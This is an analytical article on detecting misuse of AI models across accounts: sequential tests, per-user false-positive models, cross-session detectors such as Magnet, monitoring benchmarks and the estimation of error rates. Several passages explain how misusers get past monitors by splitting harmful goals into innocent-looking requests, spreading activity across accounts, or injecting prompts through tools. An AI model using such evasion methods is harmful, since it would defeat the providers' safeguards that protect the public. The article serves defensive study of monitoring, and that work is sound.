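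Even the better version flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain alarming words (such as how to "kill" a computer process), up from 0.4%. A further round of changes lowered this to 4.8%, but the guard then caught fewer requests that used persuasion.

A provider cannot learn how much the layers' errors overlap by testing each layer separately. For instance, OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with the production classifiers turned off, which measures only the model's errors. To measure the overlap, a provider has to run the model and every monitor on the same requests and count the requests that get past all of them. Karne did this with a few thousand sampled answers and an automated judge, which is well within a large provider's resources.

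## When do repeated flags show that an account is being misused?

In the running example, one flag has a 1.8% chance of being correct, and a second classifier may repeat the first one's mistakes. But a provider can also look at the account's other conversations. Suppose the 10 million daily conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and the same 100 accounts each produce one of the 100 cases of misuse every day. After 20 days, a misused account has about 18 flags in 200 conversations, while a harmless account with the average false-positive rate has an average of 0.1.

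### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that weighs each observation as it arrives and stops once the evidence is strong enough. To apply it, the provider keeps a running total for each account, starting at zero, and adds the logarithm of each new conversation's likelihood ratio.

This ratio compares a misused account with a harmless one, and most conversations on a misused account are harmless. In the example, one in ten is misuse. The classifier flags 90% of those and 0.05% of the rest, or about 9% of the account's conversations overall:

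| Conversation | On a misused account | On a harmless account | Likelihood ratio | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.05% | 0.05% | 181 | +5.2 |
| Not flagged | 90.95% | 99.95% | 0.91 | −0.094 |

An unflagged conversation is weak evidence of innocence. It takes about 55 of them to cancel one flag.

The provider acts when the total reaches an upper bound and clears the account when it reaches a lower one. Let α be the share of harmless accounts it is willing to act on by mistake and β the share of misused accounts it is willing to clear. Wald's bounds, in natural logarithms, are

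upper = ln[(1 − β) / α]

lower = ln[β / (1 − α)]

If α is 1 in 100,000 and β is 10%, the bounds are 11.4 and −2.3. Among a million accounts, 100 of them misused, the provider would act on about 90 of the misused accounts and about 10 harmless ones. The upper bound limits mistakes because a history that reaches it is about 90,000 times as likely on a misused account as on a harmless one.

An account with three flags reaches the upper bound if it has had at most 44 unflagged conversations. An account with no flags reaches the lower bound after 25 conversations. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, if the observations are independent.

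Clearing an account for good would be a mistake, because someone may steal it later, or a patient attacker may begin with 25 harmless conversations. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a version that has no lower bound at which testing stops, and that resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below. An attacker therefore can't use a long harmless history to offset later flags. But any account used for long enough will eventually reach the upper bound by chance, so the provider has to decide how often it can accept that.

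The test also depends on the assumed share of misuse. If fewer than about 2% of an account's conversations are misuse, its total tends to fall, and the test will usually miss the account. The provider could assume a share of 1% instead of 10%, but a flag would then have a likelihood ratio of 19, and the test would require at least four flags.

### Heavy users

A rule such as "review any account with three flags" is simpler, but it doesn't account for the number of unflagged conversations. A harmless developer whose software opens 300 conversations a day will have 6,000 after 20 days. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, that produces an average of three false flags, and the chance of at least three is 58%. For a harmless user with 200 conversations, the chance is about 0.015%. Raising the limit to ten flags only delays the problem, since the developer will probably reach it within ten weeks.

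The developer's flags would typically be about 2,000 conversations apart. With Page's version of the test, the total would return to zero long before the next flag, so only a cluster of flags would trigger action.

### One average, two groups

Both calculations assume that every harmless user has the same false-positive rate. Suppose instead that 99% of harmless users have a rate of 0.01%, while the other 1% are specialists, such as penetration testers and virologists, with a rate of 4%. The average is still 0.05%, so the provider's overall statistics look the same as before. But the number of harmless accounts that reach three flags in 200 conversations is very different:

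| Per million accounts | If everyone had the average rate | With the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless accounts with three flags | about 150 | about 9,900 |
| Misused accounts with three flags | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 40% | 1% |

Nearly all of the 9,900 users with at least three false flags are specialists. A specialist gets an average of eight false flags in 200 conversations and has a 99% chance of getting at least three. Only about one of the 990,000 ordinary users gets that many.

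The mistake resembles the earlier one of treating two classifiers' errors as independent. Three flags on one account are three independent pieces of evidence only if a harmless user's first false flag doesn't change the chance of a second. Here it makes a second much more likely, because specialists receive 80% of all false flags.

Wald's test gives the same wrong result if it uses the average rate. A specialist's total rises by about 0.12 per conversation, so more data strengthens the wrong conclusion, and under Page's version the total reaches the upper bound after roughly 100 conversations.

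A provider can discover this problem without knowing which accounts are harmless. If everyone had the average rate, about 95,000 accounts per million would have at least one flag. With the two groups, only about 30,000 do, and many of those have several flags. Misuse is much too rare to explain that pattern unless the provider has badly underestimated how common it is.

### Estimating each user's own rate

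The beta-binomial model replaces the single false-positive rate with a spread of rates. Each harmless user has a personal rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and the number of flags then follows from that rate. After *k* flags in *n* conversations, the estimate of the user's rate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

In effect, every new account starts with *a* imaginary flags and *b* imaginary unflagged conversations, which its real history gradually outweighs. The provider can fit *a* and *b* to the flag counts of all accounts because almost all accounts are harmless. A beta distribution with the same average and variance as the two groups has *a* = 0.015 and *b* = 30.6. It predicts that about 12,000 harmless accounts per million will reach three flags, which is somewhat too many but far closer to 9,900 than the single-rate prediction of 150.

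The estimates change quickly once flags appear:

| History of the account | Estimated false-positive rate if harmless |
|---|---|
| New | 0.05% |
| No flags in 200 conversations | 0.007% |
| One flag in 10 conversations | 2.5% |
| Eight flags in 200 conversations | 3.5% |

The provider can use these estimates in the sequential test instead of the average. The first flag on a new account still has a likelihood ratio of about 181. If it comes within the first ten conversations, the next flag has a ratio of only 3.6, because a harmless user with one flag is quite likely to get another.

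A hierarchical model adds a level between the individual and the whole population. It might estimate a typical rate for people who use a coding tool or write in a certain language, then use that rate as the starting estimate for new accounts in the group. This helps most with new users, who have little history.

The drawback is that a persistent misuser can look like a specialist. In the example, a misused account has about 18 flags in 200 conversations, and a specialist has about 8. Exactly 18 flags are about 130 times as likely on a misused account as on a specialist's. But specialists outnumber misused accounts by 100 to 1, so the probability that an account with 18 flags is being misused is only about 56%. If the pattern continues for another 20 days, the probability rises to 99%.

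Waiting helps little if the misuser misuses the model less often. Someone who misuses it every other day gets about nine flags in 200 conversations, almost as many as a specialist. The probability of misuse is then about 1%, and it will rise very slowly. A statistical model that keeps updating its estimate of the user's rate may even come to count continuing misuse as that user's normal behaviour.

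Raising the limit from three flags to 15 has the same weakness. It would catch 81 of the 100 misused accounts, but also about 150 specialists, a precision of 35%. It would also miss almost everyone who misused the model every other day. To tell those people from specialists, the provider has to look at what the conversations contain.

### Magnet

Some attacks produce no flags to count, because the user splits the work into requests that each look harmless. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested how well this works against nine models. Experts divided two goals, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, into smaller tasks. In the phishing case, one session copied an organisation's login page for a supposed website migration, and another drafted a password-reset email. The study counted an attack as successful if the combined results met at least half of a list of criteria.

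The average success rate rose from 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the tasks to 26% when they came one after another in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. The models also refused less often as the tasks were spread out. Results varied greatly between models, and splitting the tasks made little difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each combination of model, goal and method had 20 runs, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one model.

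Isak and Dressman built Magnet to detect such attacks by keeping an inventory of the attack components each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each attack, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads the responses, but not the user's requests, and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds these to the user's inventory and raises a flag when the inventory holds a large enough share of the components of any one attack. Ignoring the requests makes it harder for users to mislead the model with a false explanation, such as a claim to be studying phishing for a class.

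The test used 336 scenarios, divided between attacks and a mixture of ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. One baseline judged every session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together. All three used the same language model:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision on the balanced test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
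| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions clearly matters, but the evidence that Magnet does it better is weaker. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only about five more attacks than the 20-message detector, which could be chance. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times to crowd out the rest, the share of attacks Magnet caught fell from 73% to 66%, a smaller drop than the 20-message detector's, from 59% to 43%.

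Precision would be far lower in real use. Magnet's figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless scenarios. With the same error rates, if 100 in every million accounts were misused, it would correctly flag 75 of them and wrongly flag about 35,000 others.

Magnet's inventory also never shrinks. Harmless conversations count in the user's favour in Wald's test but have no effect in Magnet. This stops an attacker from hiding among harmless requests, but a web developer may legitimately build login forms, email templates and email software over a year. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attacks and found little effect on F1, but that doesn't show how many components a busy harmless user would collect. A provider could let old components expire, but might then miss slow attacks.

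Magnet can find only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and the study covered just two such attacks. It also assumed that the attacker used one account and did not adapt to the detector.

### Flagging an attack in time

An account's record may reveal an attack only after it is too late to stop it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore credits a monitor only if its first flag falls within a "harm window". The window opens when an AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a monitor that first flags the transcript at message 1 or message 71 gets no credit.

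The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Some show a user splitting a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, sometimes with harmless steps mixed in. Others show prompt injection through a tool such as email. The tasks come from existing test sets, and a Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's replies and most of the tool results.

These are results for monitors based on the same Gemma model on the split-up attacks, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts:

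| What the monitor does | Attacks flagged at any time | First flag within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Extracts suspicious passages, then scores them | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. Of 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, many marked preparatory steps, and one came before the transcript contained anything harmful. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. The scores in the last column are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test data. Choosing them using separate data lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

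An early flag interrupts work that is not yet harmful if the provider responds by stopping the agent, but it may be useful early evidence if the provider only adds it to the account's record. The monitors flagged few harmless transcripts, so most early flags were probably prompted by real signs of misuse.

The benchmark includes copies of the attacks in which the agent refuses just before its first harmful action. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm, but a refused request can still be evidence about the account.

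The advantage of judging actions is clearer for prompt injection. The monitor that judged the intent of the tasks ranked attacks above harmless transcripts 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the one that judged the agent's current action did so 98.5% of the time. But the user is the victim of an injection attack, so a provider that counted every harmful action against the account would punish the wrong person.

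Each transcript covers a single run rather than months of an account's history, and one language model wrote most of the text. The benchmark is most useful as a warning that a high detection rate may be weak evidence that a monitor can stop an attack at the right moment.

### Coordinated accounts

An attacker can avoid every account-level limit by spreading the work over several accounts. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* describes how to find accounts that act together on a review site. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) start from the group's effect, such as an unusual set of ratings for one product, and then look at which accounts took part.

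For each product and period, the method measures the distance between the actual distribution of ratings and the one expected from history. Even honest ratings never match the expected distribution exactly, so this distance is always somewhat above zero. If the method simply added the distances up, busy reviewers would look guilty. It therefore subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce:

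evidence = observed distance − distance expected by chance

An account's score is the sum of the evidence from every period in which it took part, counted once for each of its reviews. Evidence from ordinary periods is negative about as much as it is positive, so activity alone doesn't necessarily raise the score. An account gets a high score by repeatedly taking part in periods when something is wrong. This is close to Wald's idea, except that the evidence comes from the crowd around the account.

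The researchers tested this on historical Amazon reviews, to which they added manipulated ratings from invented accounts. As they assigned the same manipulated ratings to accounts that took part more often, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.500 (chance) to 0.797. They then compared each manipulating account with a harmless account that had the same activity. Counting reviews could not separate the two, but the new score did so with an area of 0.744. On a mixture of attacks, combining the score with a method that looks for accounts repeatedly acting together raised the area from 0.750 to 0.874.

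Applying this method to language models would require misuse to have a similar public or measurable effect. Fake reviewers must move a product's ratings to succeed, but a group that uses a model to write malware needs only the answers, and its few conversations may not visibly change any statistic in a day's traffic. The method might suit large campaigns, such as hundreds of accounts trying variants of the same jailbreak, where a provider could look for an unusual distribution of classifier scores. Nobody has shown that this works on model traffic. Guo and colleagues also exclude attackers who use each account only once, since no account then appears often enough for evidence against it to accumulate.

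### Second accounts

A misuser can evade even a well-designed sequential test by splitting activity across accounts. If the misuser with 18 flags spreads the 200 conversations evenly over nine accounts, each account has about two flags in 22 conversations, and its test total is 8.5, below the upper bound of 11.4. A ban can also fail if the user opens another account, as the Tumbler Ridge suspect did on ChatGPT.

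Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices, login tokens or internet addresses, which are harder to replace than a username. But these links can also connect accounts that belong to different people. Everyone at a university may share an internet address, and a provider that merged their records would create what looks like one very active user with many false flags. It would be safer to treat a shared address as one more piece of evidence, with its own likelihood ratio.

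The reverse problem is one account with two users. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes criminals who take over trusted customers' accounts. A sudden rise in flags could come from such a takeover or from a harmless specialist starting a new project.

### Shared business accounts

When a business builds a product on a model, its account collects the flags of all its customers. If it has 10,000 customers with 200 conversations each, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce about 1,000 false flags. One malicious customer would add 18 more, too few to distinguish from random variation.

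OpenAI can also use the identifiers that let it restrict a single customer to keep a separate record for each customer. It advises businesses to generate these "safety identifiers" by scrambling the customer's username or email address, so that the code doesn't reveal who the person is. If people can try a product without logging in, the business can send a session code instead, but the record then ends with the session. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that also passes this kind of code to Anthropic and Meta.

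According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can temporarily suspend a whole organisation's access if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organisation sends no identifiers for its customers. If the organisation does send identifiers, OpenAI can cut off just the customer concerned, after warnings and a human review. A business that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for its access back before the usual seven-day suspension ends.

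The rules for biology and chemistry have been harsher on individuals. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, as of June 2026, says that a high-confidence violation blocks an identifier completely and that OpenAI cannot unblock it. A business could presumably give a wrongly blocked customer a new identifier, but the same step would let a malicious customer back in. OpenAI asks businesses to make sure blocked users can't simply open new accounts.

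OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and it relies on the business to assign them honestly. A criminal running the business could give every request a new identifier. The provider therefore still needs to count flags across the whole organisation, adjusting for its size and the kind of work its customers do.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs under an arrangement called zero data retention, which is common in fields with strict confidentiality rules. Until recently, the safety systems for these customers judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

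Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models (Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors) for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns, and attempts to send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through.

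CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that customers objected to the retention requirement and that companies such as Microsoft restricted their staff's use of the models. 30-day retention is still the default, so the headline overstates the change. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use the Fable models without retention for internal business applications. Anthropic plans to move these customers to a system in which the monitoring data can stay in cloud storage they control. Until then, its real-time classifiers apply to their traffic.

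OpenAI previewed a similar approach, Private Safety Processing, in August. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's key. OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI has not published detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

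Much of the account-level evidence doesn't require stored conversations. Wald's test needs one number per account, and Magnet needs only a list of components. OpenAI can already limit a zero-retention customer's access when suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, so it evidently keeps some kind of tally. A tally may be fairer than an archive that deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for longer. After a few months, such an archive would still hold the evidence against an account but not the unflagged conversations that count in its favour.

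But counting flags is not enough in the hardest cases. A specialist and a moderately active misuser can have the same number of flags, and a reviewer would have to read their conversations to tell them apart. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's reviewers can read the conversations only if the customer chooses to share them. An honest business has good reason to share them when it appeals, but its contracts or the law may forbid it.

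## How can error rates be measured when misuse is rare?

The calculations so far assume that a provider knows its classifier's error rates. In practice, the provider has to estimate them from conversations that someone has checked, and reviewers mostly check conversations that the classifier flagged. In the running example, they could read all of a day's 5,090 flagged conversations and learn that 90 were misuse. They would not see the 10 cases that the classifier missed among almost 10 million unflagged conversations. If the classifier had missed 1,000 cases instead, the reviewers' results would be the same.

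Reading the flagged conversations reveals the overall false-positive rate. Almost all conversations are harmless, so the rate is very close to the number of false flags divided by the total number of conversations, or 5,000 in 10 million. The true-positive rate is much harder to measure because it depends on the number of misuse cases the classifier missed.

### Finding the misses

A provider can start by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. Only about one in a million of them is misuse, so a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly contain none. Finding none would still be compatible with 3,000 missed cases a day, which would mean a detection rate of 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier catches at least half of all misuse, reviewers would have to read about 333,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse. Random samples work much better for common violations.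 If 1% of conversations were spam and the classifier missed a fifth of it, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 misses.

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort if they sample suspicious conversations more heavily and then correct their estimates for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its number of views and its risk score from the site's safety models. Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to that chance, which removes the bias towards suspicious items. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Violations were 6 to 11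 times as common in Pinterest's samples as they would have been with sampling by views alone.

In the running example, suppose that 8 of the 10 missed cases are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers read half of those and one in 198 of the rest, or about 100,000 conversations in all. They typically find four cases in the high-scoring group, and each counts as two. They usually find nothing among the rest, but about once in 100 days they find a case that counts as 198. The estimated number of missed cases is right on average, but it is around 8 on most days and occasionally exceeds 200.

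Dobi and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the range of estimates by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as under proportional sampling because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. The method is weakest for misuse that the classifier scores as harmless. A score from a different kind of classifier would help if the two classifiers miss different kinds of misuse.

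When misuse is rare, staff can plant known examples of it in ordinary traffic and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 83% to 94%. The same examples can test human reviewers who don't know which conversations are real.

However, planted cases represent only the misuse that testers thought of, and they may be easier or harder to detect than real misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about one of its test sets for the model's own answers. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates on it do not represent those in average traffic.

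Clustering can find misuse that nobody thought to plant as a test. Software groups similar conversations, and staff read a description of each group instead of every conversation. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. Several hundred nearly identical requests from new accounts might stand out as a group even if no single request looks harmful, but ten unrelated cases would not form a group. To estimate an error rate, reviewers would still have to draw random samples from the groups.

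### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sometimes a provider knows how often a monitor fires but has nobody to check the individual flags. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and it applies equally to misuse. Write q for the flag rate, π for prevalence, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Flags come from both misuse and harmless conversations, so

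q = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the flag rate is 0.0509% and the true-positive rate is 90%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate that the provider assumes:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 12 in 100,000 | about 1,200 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
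| 0.06% | −10 in 100,000 | about −1,000 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate makes the estimated prevalence of misuse either 12 times too high or negative. A negative estimate usually means that the assumed rate, perhaps taken from a test set, is too high for the live traffic. By contrast, halving the assumed true-positive rate from 90% to 45% would only double the estimate.

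Even a provider that knew the false-positive rate exactly could not rely on one day's figures, because chance alone would shift the daily number of false flags by about 140 in either direction, which is more than the 90 true flags.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate:

Var(estimate) ≈ [Var(q) + π² × Var(TPR) + (1 − π)² × Var(FPR)] / (TPR − FPR)²

When prevalence (π) is 1 in 100,000, π² is 1 in 10 billion, so uncertainty about the true-positive rate hardly matters, while uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts almost in full. Pinterest therefore needs many confirmed negatives, items that a reviewer has checked and found harmless. In the running example, estimating prevalence to within 50% would require knowing the false-positive rate to within about 4.5 in a million. That would take roughly 95 million conversations confirmed as harmless,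 which is more than nine days of traffic.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, compares the correction with a newer method called prediction-powered inference. The newer method measures the average difference between the monitor's labels and human labels on a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the monitor's overall flag rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that its estimates vary less than the correction's in large samples. But it doesn't solve the problem of extreme rarity either, since a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about five false flags and probably no misuse.

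OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which leaves about 1 in 2,100 that would not. To make this estimate, OpenAI took de-identified conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. A labeller that wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless outputs as violations could produce about the same figure even if the model never broke the policy. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to look for large deteriorations between models, and a constant labelling error matters less for that purpose.

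Reviewers should check flags where they can instead of relying on the correction. The calculation then doesn't need the false-positive rate. If reviewers confirm 90 true flags and planted cases suggest a detection rate of 90%, the estimated total is 90 / 0.9, or 100 cases.

### Error rates that vary from case to case

The correction uses one false-positive rate, but a classifier may be wrong more often about some items than others. Dobi and colleagues show that the right rate is then an average weighted by traffic. At Pinterest, an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one view. A validation set assembled for convenience will generally have different weights, so Dobi and colleagues draw their validation cases from the same random sample as the daily estimate.

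Ignoring such variation can make a harmless group look dangerous. In the earlier example, 1 million of the 10 million daily conversations are in a language where the false-positive rate is 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The classifier flags 0.5009% of these conversations. If the provider applies the correction using the 0.05% rate it measured in English, it will conclude that about 5,000 of them are misuse, but only 10 are. Speakers of that language would seem to misuse the model 500 times as often as they do, and the provider might watch them more closely in response.

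### A monitor that never fired

If a monitor raises no flags, q is zero and the corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, such as mistakes with the customer's basket. Even allowing for the small sample, the check's detection rate was probably below 13%.

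The language model behind the check had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of one set of 220 conversations, but the pass-or-fail decision depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A provider's misuse monitor could fail in the same way if high scores never reached the review queue. No statistical correction can expose such a fault, but planting one obvious case probably would.

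### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a classifier flags none of n harmless conversations. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn). That chance falls to 5% when f × n is about 3, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the tester needs 6,000 checked harmless conversations with no false flags. A provider that wants to show this for each of 20 languages needs 120,000.

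Even 6,000 cases may not be enough. A classifier with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the maximum allowed, would still raise at least one false flag in 45% of such tests. After one false flag, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the test would need about 9,500 cases. The cases also have to be independent. Six thousand conversations from 30 people provide much less information than 6,000 from different people, because a few specialists can produce most of the false flags.

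Comparing a classifier's false positive rates in two languages takes larger samples when the rates are closer together. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference, between 0.05% and 0.5%, a tester needs at least 2,000 harmless conversations in each language. Detecting a twofold difference, between 0.05% and 0.1%, takes about 47,000 in each.

A provider with plenty of live traffic can estimate an upper limit on the false-positive rate more easily, from the share of conversations it flags. If it flags 0.02% of all conversations in a language, the false-positive rate for that language cannot be much above 0.02%, since nearly all of the conversations are harmless. But this works only after launch, and outside testers rarely have access to the traffic. It is also harder to do this by profession, because a provider may not know its users' professions.

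Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, show how little a small audit can reveal about differences between groups. They rebuilt a published child-safety classifier for TikTok videos and ran it on 790 test clips. Only 200 clips were safe, and a false-positive rate depends on those alone:

| Language detected | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
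|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.9% | 6% to 16% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.7% | 3% to 20% |
| None | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 5% to 45% |

The largest gap is eight percentage points, between English clips and those with no detected language. It rests on six errors in 58 clips and is far from statistically significant. The test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. An 80% chance would have required a false-positive rate of around 45% to 50% in the group of 12 clips. The audit therefore gives no good evidence either way on whether the classifier treats the groups differently.

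Subasi and Chudziak found clearer evidence by measuring how much of each clip's text the classifier processes, which they could do for all 790 clips. The classifier cuts off the text after 64 word pieces, and Vietnamese needs more pieces than English for the same number of characters. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English. Subasi and Chudziak did not test whether a longer limit would change any decisions. Still, a provider could check for such differences in every language without first finding any errors.

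### Mistaken reviewers and detectors that disagree

All of these methods treat the reviewer's verdict as correct. Pinterest tested this by comparing reviewers' verdicts with labels set by policy experts. In one policy area, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's and a recall 3.3 points higher. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items.

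Errors of that size would distort the results in the running example. If reviewers mistakenly confirmed 2% of the 5,000 false flags, they would report 190 cases of misuse instead of 90. The effect would be far worse among unflagged conversations, where a reviewer who was wrong about only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would report about 1,000 false misses for each real one. Anything that looks like a miss therefore needs a second, independent reading.

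Reviewers also miss things. Two reviewers for Zhang and colleagues independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had caught a real defect that the other had missed.

If two detectors make independent errors, comparing the cases they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. If one finds 90 cases of misuse, the other finds 80, and 72 cases are found by both, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. But detectors often miss the same cases. In the earlier example of shared errors, the second classifier finds only 2 of the 10 cases that the first one missed, so it finds 74 in all. The estimate becomes 90 × 74 / 72, or 92.5, which suggests that the first classifier missed two or three cases when it missed 10.

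*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), proves more generally that if the errors of several language models can depend on each other in any way, their answers alone provide no information about prevalence, however many models are used and however well they agree. Outside evidence about the error rates is necessary, though it need not be exact. Suppose a provider knows only that its classifier catches at least 50% of misuse and wrongly flags at most 0.06% of harmless conversations. With a flag rate of 0.0509%, there could be between zero and about 10,000 cases of misuse a day. If reviewers also check the flags and confirm 90 cases, the range narrows to between 90 and 180.

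Detectors may also disagree because they measure different things. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for users who insulted, threatened or pressured a model in 777,453 English conversations from a public comparison site in 2023. They used a list of text patterns and the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation system. The patterns flagged 31,755 messages and the labels flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were flagged by both. The agreement score was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

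The pattern list caught attempts to make the model ignore its instructions, which often contain no offensive language. OpenAI's labels caught requests for racist jokes and other toxic content, which were rarely aimed at the model. Together, the two methods flagged 3.0% of messages. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to judge most of the precision, corrected for it, and estimated a 0.90% rate of mistreatment aimed at the assistant.

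That correction removes false flags but does not add the cases that the detectors missed. Among 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, a human found four cases under a broader definition of mistreatment. The sample is tiny, and the confidence interval for the rate runs from 5.5% to 30.6%. But if those 29 messages were typical of unflagged messages, even a 5.5% rate would mean more missed cases than the corrected estimate's total.

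### Bans and appeals

Most providers publish counts of their actions rather than error rates. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table adds the company's figures from its reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
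|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless accounts that Anthropic banned, because the number of harmless accounts is not in the reports. Reversals per ban is closer to the share of bans that were wrong, but it counts only mistakes that a user appealed and Anthropic then recognised. Reversals per appeal covers only the 3.5% of banned users who appealed.

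The estimated number of wrongful bans depends heavily on what is assumed about users who did not appeal. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, there would have been 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. If the users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as appeals succeeded, there would have been about 1.2 million. With 100 million harmless accounts, a number invented for illustration, the false-positive rate would be 0.04% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

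People who run networks of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, which makes the higher figure less plausible. But a harmless user may move to a competitor instead of appealing. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that not every innocent person whose content Meta blocks will appeal, and that some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others. If speakers of one language rarely appealed, the statistics would show few reversals for them even if the classifier often got them wrong.

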